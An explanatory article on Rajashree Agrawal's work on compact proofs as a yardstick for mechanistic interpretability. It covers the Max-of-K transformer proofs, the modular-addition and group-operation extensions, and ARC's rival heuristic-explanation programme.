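# Rajashree Agrawal on proofs as the test of interpretability

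## The argument, and Agrawal's part in it

Rajashree Agrawal is a machine learning researcher and a co-founder of the company Theorem Labs. According to her profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, she has worked since 2023 on interpretability, on adversarial robustness (how well models hold up against hostile inputs) and on measuring and forecasting how well AI can do research. She is the second of eight authors on *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced compact proofs and proposed grading explanations of neural networks by turning them into formal proofs.

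A neural network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the network performs well, but nobody writes down the procedure they end up carrying out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure by reverse engineering the weights into an algorithm that people can understand, roughly as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable code. They might conclude, for example, that one part of the network finds the largest number in the input and another part copies it to the output.

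Such an explanation can be convincing and still be wrong. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) open with two research groups that studied the same algebraic task and published mechanisms that both looked valid but contradict each other. People had worked those mechanisms out by hand and could argue about them, but explanations made by machines are harder to judge. OpenAI used one GPT model to label the neurons of another. In *40*, a 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, Jason Gross told Daniel Filan that he liked this work but found it hard to say how far anyone should trust the labels.

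Automation also creates a problem, because a system that searches for explanations will optimise whatever score its builders give it. If worthless explanations can score well, it will find them. In *Compact Proofs*, a talk at the Topos Institute, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) posed this as a thought experiment: if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow, could anyone build an automated pipeline for explaining models and have good reason to trust it?

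### Compression and faithfulness

The argument starts from two requirements. An explanation should be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the mechanism the network uses (the authors also call this correspondence). It should also be compressed, meaning that it is much shorter than a full record of the network's computation on every input.

Researchers already had several tests of faithfulness. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of seminar slides that predates the paper, Gross complained that they had no test of compression, and that this made the existing tests easy to game. His example is the explanation "I ran the model". A record of every step of the computation on every relevant input is perfectly faithful, but it is useless for many purposes and too long to produce for any large network. Compression alone is also insufficient, since "This network's accuracy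 lies somewhere between 0% and 100%" is short but true of every network.

A formal proof can measure both demands, faithfulness and compression. Suppose someone uses an explanation of a network to try to prove that the network gets at least 90% of its answers right. The proof has to hold for the real weights, so wherever the explanation departs from what the network does, the prover must assume the worst possible effect and lower the bound accordingly. A more faithful explanation needs smaller allowances, which brings the proved bound closer to the true accuracy. This closeness, called bound tightness, measures faithfulness, and proof length, the computation needed to check the proof, measures compression.

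The two useless explanations above correspond to two extreme proofs. The brute-force proof consists of running the network on every input and counting the right answers. Its bound equals the true accuracy, but the proof quickly becomes too long, because each additional token (a word or piece of a word) that a text model reads multiplies the number of possible inputs by the size of the vocabulary. The trivial proof uses no information about the network and concludes only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is a vacuous bound. Between these extremes, checking more inputs tightens the bound in proportion to the added length. For example, running a perfectly accurate network on half its inputs and counting the rest as mistakes proves that its accuracy is at least 50%. Gross described this linear trade-off to Filan as the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding of the network.

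A good explanation of a network lets a proof reach the same bound with less computation. Gross gives the modest example that a language model probably treats two capitalisations of the same word alike in almost all cases. Someone who can establish this with little computation can check one case and count both. Deeper understanding should allow bigger groups of inputs. If someone sorts millions of inputs into a few thousand groups, bounds the worst case in each, and still gets a tight overall bound, they must have correctly identified which differences between inputs the network ignores.

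### What a proof consists of

Every theorem in the 2024 paper has the same form:

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Here M is the network, t an input, l its correct label, f a scoring function, and E the average over a chosen distribution of inputs and labels. The formula means that the network's expected score is at least b. Gross and colleagues took f to be accuracy (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and weighted all inputs equally, but any formally specified measure of performance would work. The theorem concerns one particular set of network weights and covers the whole distribution. Earlier work was mostly narrower, verifying that a given model is robust to small changes around an input, or vaguer, bounding how well the models produced by a training procedure tend to generalise.

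The proof has two parts. One is a program, C, which takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, that for any weights this number is no higher than the network's true expected score. C's output for the network of interest is the b in the theorem. For the brute-force proof, C tries every input and returns the share that the network gets right, and Q is so easy that Gross and colleagues left it to their Topos audience as an exercise. For a shorter proof, C takes shortcuts that the explanation suggests. Because Q has to hold for all weights, including those of networks that work quite differently, the bound is still true if the explanation is mistaken, though it will be low.

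Strictly, the proof is Q together with a complete trace of C's run. But a network's weights alone are far longer than any reasonable Q, so the authors approximate proof length by the length of the trace. They estimate it in arithmetic operations and also work out how it grows as the network and its inputs get larger. They don't count the effort of finding the proof. Gross explained to Filan that this excludes both the time spent studying the network and the work of discovering any complicated string that the prover copies into the proof.

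The word "proof" needs two qualifications. Gross and colleagues argued for Q on paper, without a proof assistant (software in which a machine checks each step). Q also concerns exact real numbers, whereas computers run networks on rounded ones. They sketch how to close that gap but leave the work for later. These limitations matter little for comparing explanations, but they would matter to someone who wanted a certificate for a system in use.

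### Pessimal ablation and causal scrubbing

A common way to test an explanation is ablation. Researchers replace the parts of the network that are unimportant according to the explanation, usually with zeros, averages, or values from another input, and see whether the network still performs. Gross and colleagues instead use the values that hurt performance most, which they call pessimal ablation. If the network would still score b with every unexplained part at its worst, this proves that the unmodified network scores at least b. Trying every worst case separately would take too long, so they construct a smaller set of simplified inputs and prove that success on those implies success on the rest.

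The most similar method is causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan, later a co-author of the compact proofs paper, proposed with others in 2022. In Filan's summary, a researcher names the part of the network responsible for some behaviour, randomises everything else, and checks whether the behaviour survives. A proof is a harsher test because it has to account for worst-case errors, which add up, while random errors tend to cancel. Gross compared the extra work to explaining how a person grows and also having to show, for every poison that might kill someone, that nothing in the body acts like it.

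Gross also objects to causal scrubbing because the explanation "the whole network" gets a perfect score, since it leaves nothing to randomise. Counting the parts an explanation names does not help much, because someone could name a single part and say it runs the entire network. Filan suggested measuring an explanation in bits instead, as if compressing a file. Gross replied with the example of a network that computes the maximum of its inputs perfectly. "It computes the maximum" is short and correct, but it doesn't explain how this network does it. A prover who starts from that sentence still has to connect it to the weights, which takes computation.

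This objection works against causal scrubbing as a complete grade, but it is weak against causal scrubbing as a test of faithfulness, because the brute-force proof is the same degenerate explanation and is also perfectly faithful. Its length reveals the problem, and one can measure length without worst-case reasoning. Gross seems to accept this. He called causal scrubbing a good answer to the question of how faithful an explanation is, and he expects a probabilistic version of compact proofs to look a lot like it. That version would count the total computation needed to establish that the explanation matches the network and to work out what the explanation predicts. Filan added in defence of causal scrubbing that it had already produced unwelcome results, since explanations held up less well under it than researchers had thought.

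### Proof length as a measure of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess compact proofs against a list of virtues drawn from the philosophy of science, alongside three methods that both produce and evaluate explanations. Compact proofs only evaluate explanations, but they can evaluate any causal account of a mechanism, whatever method produced it. The two authors use the tightness of the bound to represent accuracy and the compactness of the proof to represent simplicity. There is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, and a good explanation makes better combinations possible. They conclude that the method is promising and takes many of the virtues into account, but warn that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

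This favourable verdict comes partly from a contributor to the work. Louis Jaburi supplied the text of one of the proofs in the 2024 paper, and the Topos slides list him as a member of the team. He and Kola Ayonrinde are also more guarded about simplicity than their overall judgement suggests. They distinguish the number of things an explanation posits, the number of bits it takes to state, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which one is right for interpretability.

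Proof length counts steps of computation, which isn't exactly any of these. Gross himself pointed out to Filan that this count can be very different from brevity, since a loop that is quick to write down may take very long to run. When machines produce the explanations, it makes sense to count the computation needed to check them. It is much less clear whether that count also tracks what people find simple.

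### A yardstick or a guarantee

The claim that proofs are a good yardstick for explanations is independent of the claim that interpretability should deliver guarantees about deployed models. A brute-force proof about a small network gives a perfect guarantee without explaining anything. Researchers could also use proofs to rank explanations of toy networks even if nobody ever proved anything about a commercial model.

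Gross told Filan that the project began as a search for guarantees and then "morphed" into a search for a way to measure understanding. Proofs about networks are very hard to get, but interpretability researchers can already use the lessons. Both aims appear in the joint texts. Gross and colleagues open their paper by presenting formally verified proofs as one approach to making powerful AI safe, and say that large models will need compact ones. In an appendix on larger models, they describe the approach as a metric for the quality of understanding and say that they are not offering a general solution to scaling interpretability. In the Topos talk, guarantees come third among the reasons for wanting a metric, after optimisation and automation, and with a "maybe". The slides for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*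 (2024), have a one-line summary that mentions only the metric.

In the joint texts, Agrawal and the co-authors argue that proofs can serve as a yardstick and hope that they can also provide a guarantee. Their experiments, on a toy network that picks the largest of several numbers, are mainly evidence about the yardstick. A useful guarantee would also need a different theorem. As Filan objected, people who fear dangerous models worry about rare disasters, and average accuracy is little evidence about those. Gross answered that the proofs already split the inputs into cases, so a prover can reweight the cases or rule out failures altogether, though this might make the bounds much worse. That answers the formal part of the objection, but someone would still have to write a scoring function that defines what counts as a disaster.

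Using proofs to test interpretability also has a weakness. Gross and colleagues claim that the challenges in proving things about networks are challenges in understanding them, so a proof that can't be shortened is a sign that something remains unexplained. But part of the difficulty comes from structureless noise, the small leftovers in the weights that no known explanation covers, and they suspect that there is often no short reason why these errors don't accumulate. If they are right, a worst-case proof penalizes an explanation for omitting something that nobody could have supplied. In the early seminar slides, Gross asked whether anyone wants an explanation of the noise. If not, a probabilistic test in the style of causal scrubbing would be fairer.

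### Who did what

In their note on contributions, Gross and colleagues write that Gross led the project, conceived the proofs approach, devised the proof strategies, ran the main experiments and wrote up the formal proofs. They credit Agrawal with steering the project's direction, contributing to the preliminary experiment (on a network that picks the larger of two numbers), developing pessimal ablation, working on how to frame the results, and writing some of the text. Chan led the writing. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with a rival approach to the same problem, paid for the work.

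Pessimal ablation is therefore the part of the argument that can most clearly be credited to Agrawal. Her other views are hard to separate from those of her co-authors. A web search found no essay, talk or interview about compact proofs by Agrawal alone. ML Anthology's *Agrawal, Rajashree* lists twelve publications, counting workshop and conference versions separately. Besides the compact proofs paper, they include a study, with fifteen co-authors, of whether image-based attacks carry over between vision-language models. The account of how the project changed its aim is Gross's, and it is unclear whether Agrawal shares it.

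## Proofs about a small transformer that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested their idea on a model that takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. They call the task Max-of-K, where K is how many numbers the model takes, and they chose K = 4 because it is the largest K for which they could still run the brute-force proof and compare the other proofs with it. They wanted the simplest setting in which to test whether anyone can reason formally about a model with less computation than trying every input, because engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, and none comparable to a large language model.

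The models are small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with one layer and a single attention head (the component that sets how much weight each part of the input gets). The authors trained 151 of them, identical except for the random seed, on 384,000 random sequences each, less than 2.5% of all possible inputs. On average, the trained models get 99.92% of all sequences right. The authors ran 102 proof strategies on these models, then reused the strategies on 604 more models that read five, ten or twenty numbers.

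### What the models learned

Apart from some small effects of position, each model amounts to three tables with 64 rows and 64 columns. For the input t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, the output is

a₁V[t₁] + a₂V[t₂] + a₃V[t₃] + a₄V[t₄] + D[t₄]

Each row of V and D holds 64 scores, one for every possible answer, and the model picks the answer with the highest total. The weights a₁ to a₄ are the attention each number gets, and they add up to 1. They come from the third table, S, with each aᵢ proportional to exp(S[t₄, tᵢ]). D is the direct path, which lets the final number affect the output without going through attention.

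Agrawal and colleagues examined one model with ordinary interpretability methods, then confirmed their interpretation on all 151. S rises steadily with the size of the number being weighed and hardly depends on the final number. The average rise is 1.24 per step, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and about 41 times as much as the number three below. V then copies whatever gets the attention, because the highest score in each row usually belongs to the row's own number. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four inputs are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. D and the effects of position contribute very little. Deleting the part of attention that depends on position changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

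In the seminar slides, Gross gives the example input 40, 62, 3, 0. The model scores the answer 62 at 32.6 and its neighbours 61 and 63 at 16.8 and 0.6.

S is also very nearly a matrix of rank one, meaning a single column multiplied by a single row, and the shorter proofs exploit this. Any matrix is a sum of such pieces, each with a size called its singular value. In S the largest piece is on average about 620 times the size of the next. That piece encodes the rule "attend more to larger numbers", and the rest looks like noise.

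### Three classes of proof

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross says this takes only about a minute and a half for four numbers but soon becomes infeasible for longer inputs. For twenty numbers, the authors estimate that it would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3.

The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, groups sequences by their largest number, their final number and one other. It relies on attention producing a weighted average, which is at its worst when all the weight falls on the worst item. Applying that rule directly would assume that the model gives no attention to the largest number, which proves only 0% accuracy. The proof therefore fixes the largest and final numbers and bounds the worst way of filling the other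 positions. Checking only copies of a single number in those positions is provably enough. For the input 40, 62, 3, 0, the proof checks simpler sequences such as 40, 62, 40, 0 and 3, 62, 3, 0. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. This leaves 1,048,576 cases, and each needs little work because the prover computes the tables only once.

The cubic proof uses surprisingly little of the mechanism. Gross told Filan that it needs only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token. The argument doesn't depend on that token being the largest number, and everything else counts as error.

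To avoid going through every combination of three numbers, the sub-cubic proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers alike, which leaves about 65,536 cases. In the model that the authors studied most closely, a wrong number that got all the attention could typically favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. But attention falls so fast as numbers get smaller that a number three below the largest can favour a wrong answer by only about 1.1 points, and a number four below by only about 0.3. The largest number's own row usually favours the right answer by at least 7 points, so when the gap is big enough, the prover can assume the worst about the smaller numbers without losing much. The proof counts sequences with a smaller gap, about 6.9% of all sequences, as mistakes.

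Someone still has to find the right gap for each case, and the paper's simple method for this takes longer than the brute-force proof. The search doesn't add to the proof's length, because the proof includes a table of the gaps and only has to check that they work.

The 100 sub-cubic strategies combine five ways of handling the direct path, ten ways of handling the leftovers in S, and the choice of whether to use a trick called "mean+diff". The following averages over the 151 models come from the paper's December 2024 version. "Low-rank" means the proof keeps the main pieces of a table and bounds the remainder. "Quadratic" means it bounds the remainder with even less computation, in proportion to the number of weights involved.

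| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention | 0.675 | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 0.610 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Quadratic attention | 0.316 | 2^21 | 2^12 |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 0.283 | 2^21 | 2^13 |

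The cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. On longer inputs, it proves average accuracies of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, each in under two minutes. These results on longer inputs are the strongest in the paper, because nobody could run the brute-force proof for twenty numbers.

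The sub-cubic results are less impressive. Their operation count stays at 2^21 or 2^22 while the bound falls from 0.70 to 0.28. The later strategies would have an advantage only in larger models, where the computation they need for attention and the direct path grows more slowly. Even there, every strategy has to multiply out V, the copying table, in full, because Agrawal and coauthors never found a way to handle it with less computation.

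### The mean+diff trick

Much of the accuracy in the sub-cubic proofs depends on how the prover adds up worst cases. Suppose a total depends on three quantities, but the prover only has enough compute to examine two at a time. The simple method is to find the worst value of each part of the total separately and add the results. This always gives a valid bound, but the two worst cases may be unable to occur together.

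If f = −10y and g = 10y + z, where y and z can each be 0 or 1, then f + g = z, which has a minimum of 0. Minimising f and g separately gives −10 for f (at y = 1) and 0 for g (at y = 0 and z = 0). Their total, −10, is too low because it uses y = 1 for f and y = 0 for g.

The prover first averages g over z, which gives 10y + 0.5, and adds that average to f. The sum is 0.5 for every y. The rest of g is z − 0.5, which is at least −0.5. Adding the two minima gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the prover finds the true minimum without examining f and z together.

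The trick gives a valid bound for any functions, but the bound is good only if g varies little with z. Otherwise it can be worse than the simple method's bound. The prover therefore needs to know which parts of the model barely depend on which inputs, and interpretability can supply this. For the sub-cubic proof in the table, the trick raises the bound from 0.349 to 0.702 and barely changes the proof's length.

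### Do shorter proofs need understanding?

Lawrence Chan devised a quantity called unexplained dimensionality to measure how much understanding a proof uses. It is the number of values someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct. The brute-force proof makes no such assumptions, so it leaves 2³⁰ values, one score for each of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ sequences. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, which are the entries in the three tables, 4,096 in each, and in some small tables for position.

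Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and call the correlation suggestive. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of the drop in unexplained dimensions occurs between brute force and the cubic proof, with hardly any trend among the sub-cubic proofs. The two measures are also related by construction, since unexplained dimensionality counts what a proof has to check by enumeration, and enumeration makes proofs long.

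The authors' qualitative examples are more persuasive. They don't understand how the weights behind V copy 64 different numbers through only 32 internal dimensions, and this is the part of the proof they couldn't shorten. They also found that replacing every row of D with the average row hardly affects the bound, so the direct path barely depends on the final number. They suggest comparing strategies on a given model, because the one that gives the tightest bound indicates where the model has structure.

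However, a proof requires only as much understanding of the model as it takes to meet the limit on the proof's length. None of the proofs uses the fact that S rises almost linearly with the size of the number, though any interpretability researcher would want to report it. According to the paper, an automated search for compact proofs couldn't be expected to find this fact either.

To test whether the bounds measure faithfulness, they used the natural variation among the 151 models. The explanation "S is rank one" is more accurate for models whose S is closer to rank one. If bounds measure faithfulness, these models should get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length, and they do. For the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one explains 41% of the variation in the bound (R² = 0.41). For the other values of K, the figure ranges from 22% to 42%. The effect is small. Going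 by the fitted line, a model one standard deviation closer to rank one than average gets a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher. Part of the effect is also arithmetic, because this strategy calculates its allowance for error from the largest singular value of the leftovers, so larger leftovers automatically worsen the bound.

When Gross and colleagues pool all the strategies, the pattern reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. They present this as a puzzle in their conference slides. In the paper, they argue that people use extra understanding to compress further, and that compression loses information unless the model is perfectly compressible. Understanding reduces this loss, as the mean+diff rows show, but doesn't remove it.

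Gross put the general claim more strongly to Filan, calling the search for reasonably sized proofs "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can succeed at it without understanding the network. The experiments can't establish this, because the 755 models all have the same simple architecture and do versions of one task, and the paper reports little variation in how the main 151 work. The 100 sub-cubic strategies are combinations of a few choices, so they are not 100 independent tests. The results do show that understanding can make a proof far shorter in at least one case, and that more faithful interpretations give tighter bounds, as predicted. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

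### How small errors compound

The steep fall in the bounds comes mostly from structureless noise, and the attention table S is the clearest example. The model stores four smaller matrices (an embedding for the final number, a query matrix, a key matrix, and an embedding for the number being weighed) whose product is S, rather than S itself. Multiplying them out takes a lot of computation, so the shortest proofs have to avoid it.

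The prover therefore works on the four matrices separately. It first removes the one or two largest pieces from each, which contain the rule about attending to larger numbers. The remaining entries are small and look like random draws from a bell curve. The prover then shows that the product of the four leftovers is too small to change the model's answers.

In the model examined most closely, noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Moving from one number to the next changes the score by about 7, so the noise can't give 41 a higher score than 42. But finding the 1.85 bound requires multiplying out the matrices. Otherwise, the prover has to assume that the most harmful direction in each matrix lines up with that of the next, and the error allowances for the matrices multiply.

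How loose the bound is depends on how much computation the prover uses. The best method that avoids the full product gives a bound of 5.67, which is less than one step between numbers. Multiplying the largest singular values of the four leftovers gives about 43. A method whose computation is only proportional to the number of weights gives 97, so the proof has to allow for the model confusing numbers almost 14 apart. This method produces the quadratic rows at the bottom of the table. A cruder method, based on the overall size of each matrix, gives 2,732. The entire range from 0 to 63 spans only about 440 points on this scale, so the proof can no longer rule anything out and its bound is vacuous.

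Filan asked why anyone should avoid multiplying four matrices, which takes little compute compared with running the model on every input. Gross agreed that it doesn't take much compute here. But in networks with nonlinear steps between the matrices, the prover would have to consider all the ways those steps could interact, which soon takes as much compute as running the model on every input. Restricting the proofs to methods that use little compute is therefore practice for larger networks. The Alignment Research Center's response, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, treats worst-case error terms as the basic problem with guarantees for large networks.

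### Is it really noise?

When the paper came out, a reader asked whether the authors had tried replacing the supposed noise with random numbers that have similar statistics. The reader argued that if the altered model worked just as well, they would have a model in which that part was certainly noise, even if the original remained unproved.

One of the authors answered that this resembles causal scrubbing, which however substitutes activations from other inputs instead of random numbers. The authors had also run a version of the test, replacing the leftovers in the four matrices with random values 100 times and measuring the largest resulting difference in attention scores. It averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real figure of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers have some structure.

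The errors are larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training data, because when the largest number in a random sequence is high, the runner-up is more likely to be well below it, and a little noise does less harm. If so, training put less pressure on the model to remove noise there. But this hidden structure accounts for very little of the proof's difficulty. The gap between 1.31 and 1.85 is tiny compared with the gap between 1.85 and 97, and purely random leftovers would have been nearly as hard to bound.

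In the same reply, the author mentioned very preliminary results from other toy models, in which random replacement weakened the bounds about as sharply as worst-case reasoning did. He or she inferred that leftovers that are truly noise but can't be proved harmless may be fairly rare. That would support the view that a proof that can't be shortened usually points to something unexplained, although on Max-of-K the known obstacle is mostly noise.

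### Limits of the experiment

The models have no MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each token's internal representation, and no layer norm, which rescales those representations. Both are standard in transformers, and both would interfere with the simple three-table description that the proofs depend on. The authors list these omissions among the paper's limitations, along with the toy task and the copying table that they couldn't compress. They also acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight. The fact about the direct path, their example of understanding gained from a proof, was already visible in their plot of the table.

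## Modular addition, and whether proofs can reach large models

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to an MLP layer, which the Max-of-K networks lacked. Its networks add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and output the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. Each network has one MLP layer with 512 neurons, gives both numbers constant and equal attention, and gets every sum right.

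Earlier researchers had worked out most of the rest. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock with 59 hours. It uses a handful of these circles, each with a different frequency, which is how far the angle advances from one number to the next. At frequency k, the number a sits at angle ka. The network averages the positions of a and b, which gives a point in the direction k(a+b)/2. The score for a possible answer c should be cos(k(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is right, so the network first has to double the angle.

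The MLP layer does the doubling. Earlier papers had confirmed this by running the layer on every input, but by the standard of compact proofs, such a check shows no understanding of how the layer works.

### A layer that adds up boxes

Each neuron applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Yip and colleagues found that almost every neuron works mainly at one frequency. Neuron i shifts the incoming angle by some amount φᵢ and the outgoing angle by almost exactly 2φᵢ, and these shifts lie roughly evenly around the circle. Apart from a factor that is the same for every neuron, the neurons of one frequency add this to the score of answer c:

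Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)] · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

This is how schoolbooks approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one box, with wᵢ as its width and the rest of the term as its height. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over the whole circle:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is the score the network needs.

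To turn this into a proof, the prover has to bound the gap between the boxes and the curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance x from the point where a neuron samples the curve, the box and the curve differ by at most 2x. Adding up these differences takes one short calculation per neuron and gives a single bound for all inputs. A second error term covers outgoing shifts that aren't exactly double. ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and the bound applies only to the nonlinear half, |x|/2, because the prover can handle the linear half with a simple table.

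Brute force takes as many steps as the number of inputs times the number of weights, which here is 3,481 × 65,536, or about 228 million, ignoring constant factors. Yip and colleagues aimed for the sum of the two numbers instead, about 69,000, which amounts to one pass over the parameters plus one over the data. They regard this as the theoretical limit, and Gross told Filan that the proof for this layer roughly reaches it.

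The bounds are loose. The most closely studied network uses four frequencies, and its measured error is 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size. The proved bounds are 48% to 70%, where 100% would be vacuous. They also apply only to the layer's output, so unlike the Max-of-K proofs, they don't establish an accuracy for the whole network.

The bounds are loose because boxes that are too high in one place partly cancel boxes that are too low in another, and the authors don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. Gross said that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he found that he didn't understand something, and he gave this as his example. This example is better support for using proofs as a test of understanding than Max-of-K, where the main obstacle was noise.

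The explanation doesn't fit every network. It requires each neuron's incoming and outgoing frequencies to match, and this was true of every neuron in 100 of the 151 networks Yip and colleagues trained. They also explained why the scores mostly don't weaken when a and b are on opposite sides of a circle, as they should according to the earlier account. Each neuron carries a second, weaker signal at twice its main frequency, which helps in exactly those cases. Unlike the Max-of-K work, this produced a new insight, but they found it by studying the scores and weights, not through a failed proof.

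### Two rival explanations put to the test

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to other algebraic operations. Gross advised the project, but Agrawal is not an author. In the paper's main example, the network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of such networks.

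The authors developed a fuller explanation that combines parts of both. In their proof, they use it to build an idealised network so symmetrical that running it once is enough to check it on all inputs. They then bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the right answer wins by more than that distance in the idealised network, it must also win in the real one.

On average this took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and it proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks. For most of the others, the proven bound was near 0%. Wu and colleagues examined these failures and found that many of the networks departed from the explanation. They also tried to build a proof from an earlier explanation, which describes neurons by the groups of inputs they treat alike, and got a bound of 0% for every network.

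The team behind that earlier explanation had supported it with experiments that altered parts of the network. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network for which the explanation can't be right, and the results still supported it. The attempt at a proof had exposed a gap that the usual kind of test missed, which is the best evidence so far that proofs are a useful way to judge explanations. But Wu and colleagues warn against treating a vacuous bound as strong evidence against an explanation, since the prover may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

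Gross told Filan that the methods for bounding errors in Max-of-K worked exactly the same way in both later papers, and that the symmetry Yip found in modular addition inspired the work on groups. The explanations did not carry over as easily. Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools to be at all practical.

### The numbers for a language model

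A language model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Even if it read only four tokens at a time, there would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 200 years. A cubic proof would need about 10¹⁴ cases, which would take about a day and a half at the same rate. A quadratic proof would need about 2.5 × 10⁹ cases, which would take about 2.5 seconds.

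The last two figures, though they look manageable, assume a network as simple as the Max-of-K ones. For those networks, the proofs shorter than the cubic one guaranteed an average accuracy of about 70% at best. Nonlinear layers make the problem much worse because the complexity then grows exponentially with depth, as Yip and colleagues point out.

### The case against guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) welcomed the Max-of-K results but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. ARC gives the example of an image network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later neuron. Most researchers would accept this connection as part of the explanation for the later neuron's behaviour. A prover would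 also have to show that no other neuron cancels out the first neuron's effect.

ARC adds that it is hard to prove an absence of structure. The digits of π look random, so it is natural to guess that a tenth of them are zeros, but when ARC published its argument in 2024, mathematicians considered a proof out of reach. If the unexplained parts of a network's weights are like the digits of π, studying them more closely won't shorten a proof about the network.

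ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no further structure until someone points it out. They give a best guess that people can revise, such as that one tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC (not the Wu of the group-operations paper), wrote such an explanation for the Max-of-K model. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimate of the model's accuracy is much closer to the true value than what the proofs give.

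However, an estimate can be too high when the network contains structure that nobody has noticed, which is a serious weakness for anyone worried about hidden failures. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure would make the conclusions reliable.

### Surprise accounting

ARC grades a heuristic explanation by adding the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning everything it takes as given, to the surprise that the network's behaviour still holds for someone who has the explanation. These two quantities correspond to proof length and bound tightness, but both are measured in bits, so they give a single score.

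ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise.

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
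| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so after the first observation each TRUE adds log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, to the total instead of 1. The pattern of NOT gates barely reduces the total by itself, but together with the last observation it shows that the two halves of the circuit always output opposite values. One half is therefore always TRUE, and so is the circuit's output.

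The second row shows an advantage over compact proofs. Noticing the OR gate removes more than half of the surprise, even though it doesn't prove anything about the output. A worst-case proof doesn't reflect partial understanding like this. Wu and colleagues concede, for example, that the earlier explanation with a bound of 0% explains part of what the networks do. But agreeing on what counts as one bit is much harder in a language model than in a small circuit.

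### ARC's programme in 2026

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling can with the same computation. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the risk. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total. ARC intends its explanations for an algorithm and doesn't expect people to be able to read them, since they may be as large and incomprehensible as the network.

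In 2026 ARC reached this goal for networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the new method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. But random weights are the easiest case for a method that assumes no structure by default. ARC has yet to extend the method to trained networks and expects that to be much harder. Even tiny networks are still difficult to understand fully. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remain uninterpreted.

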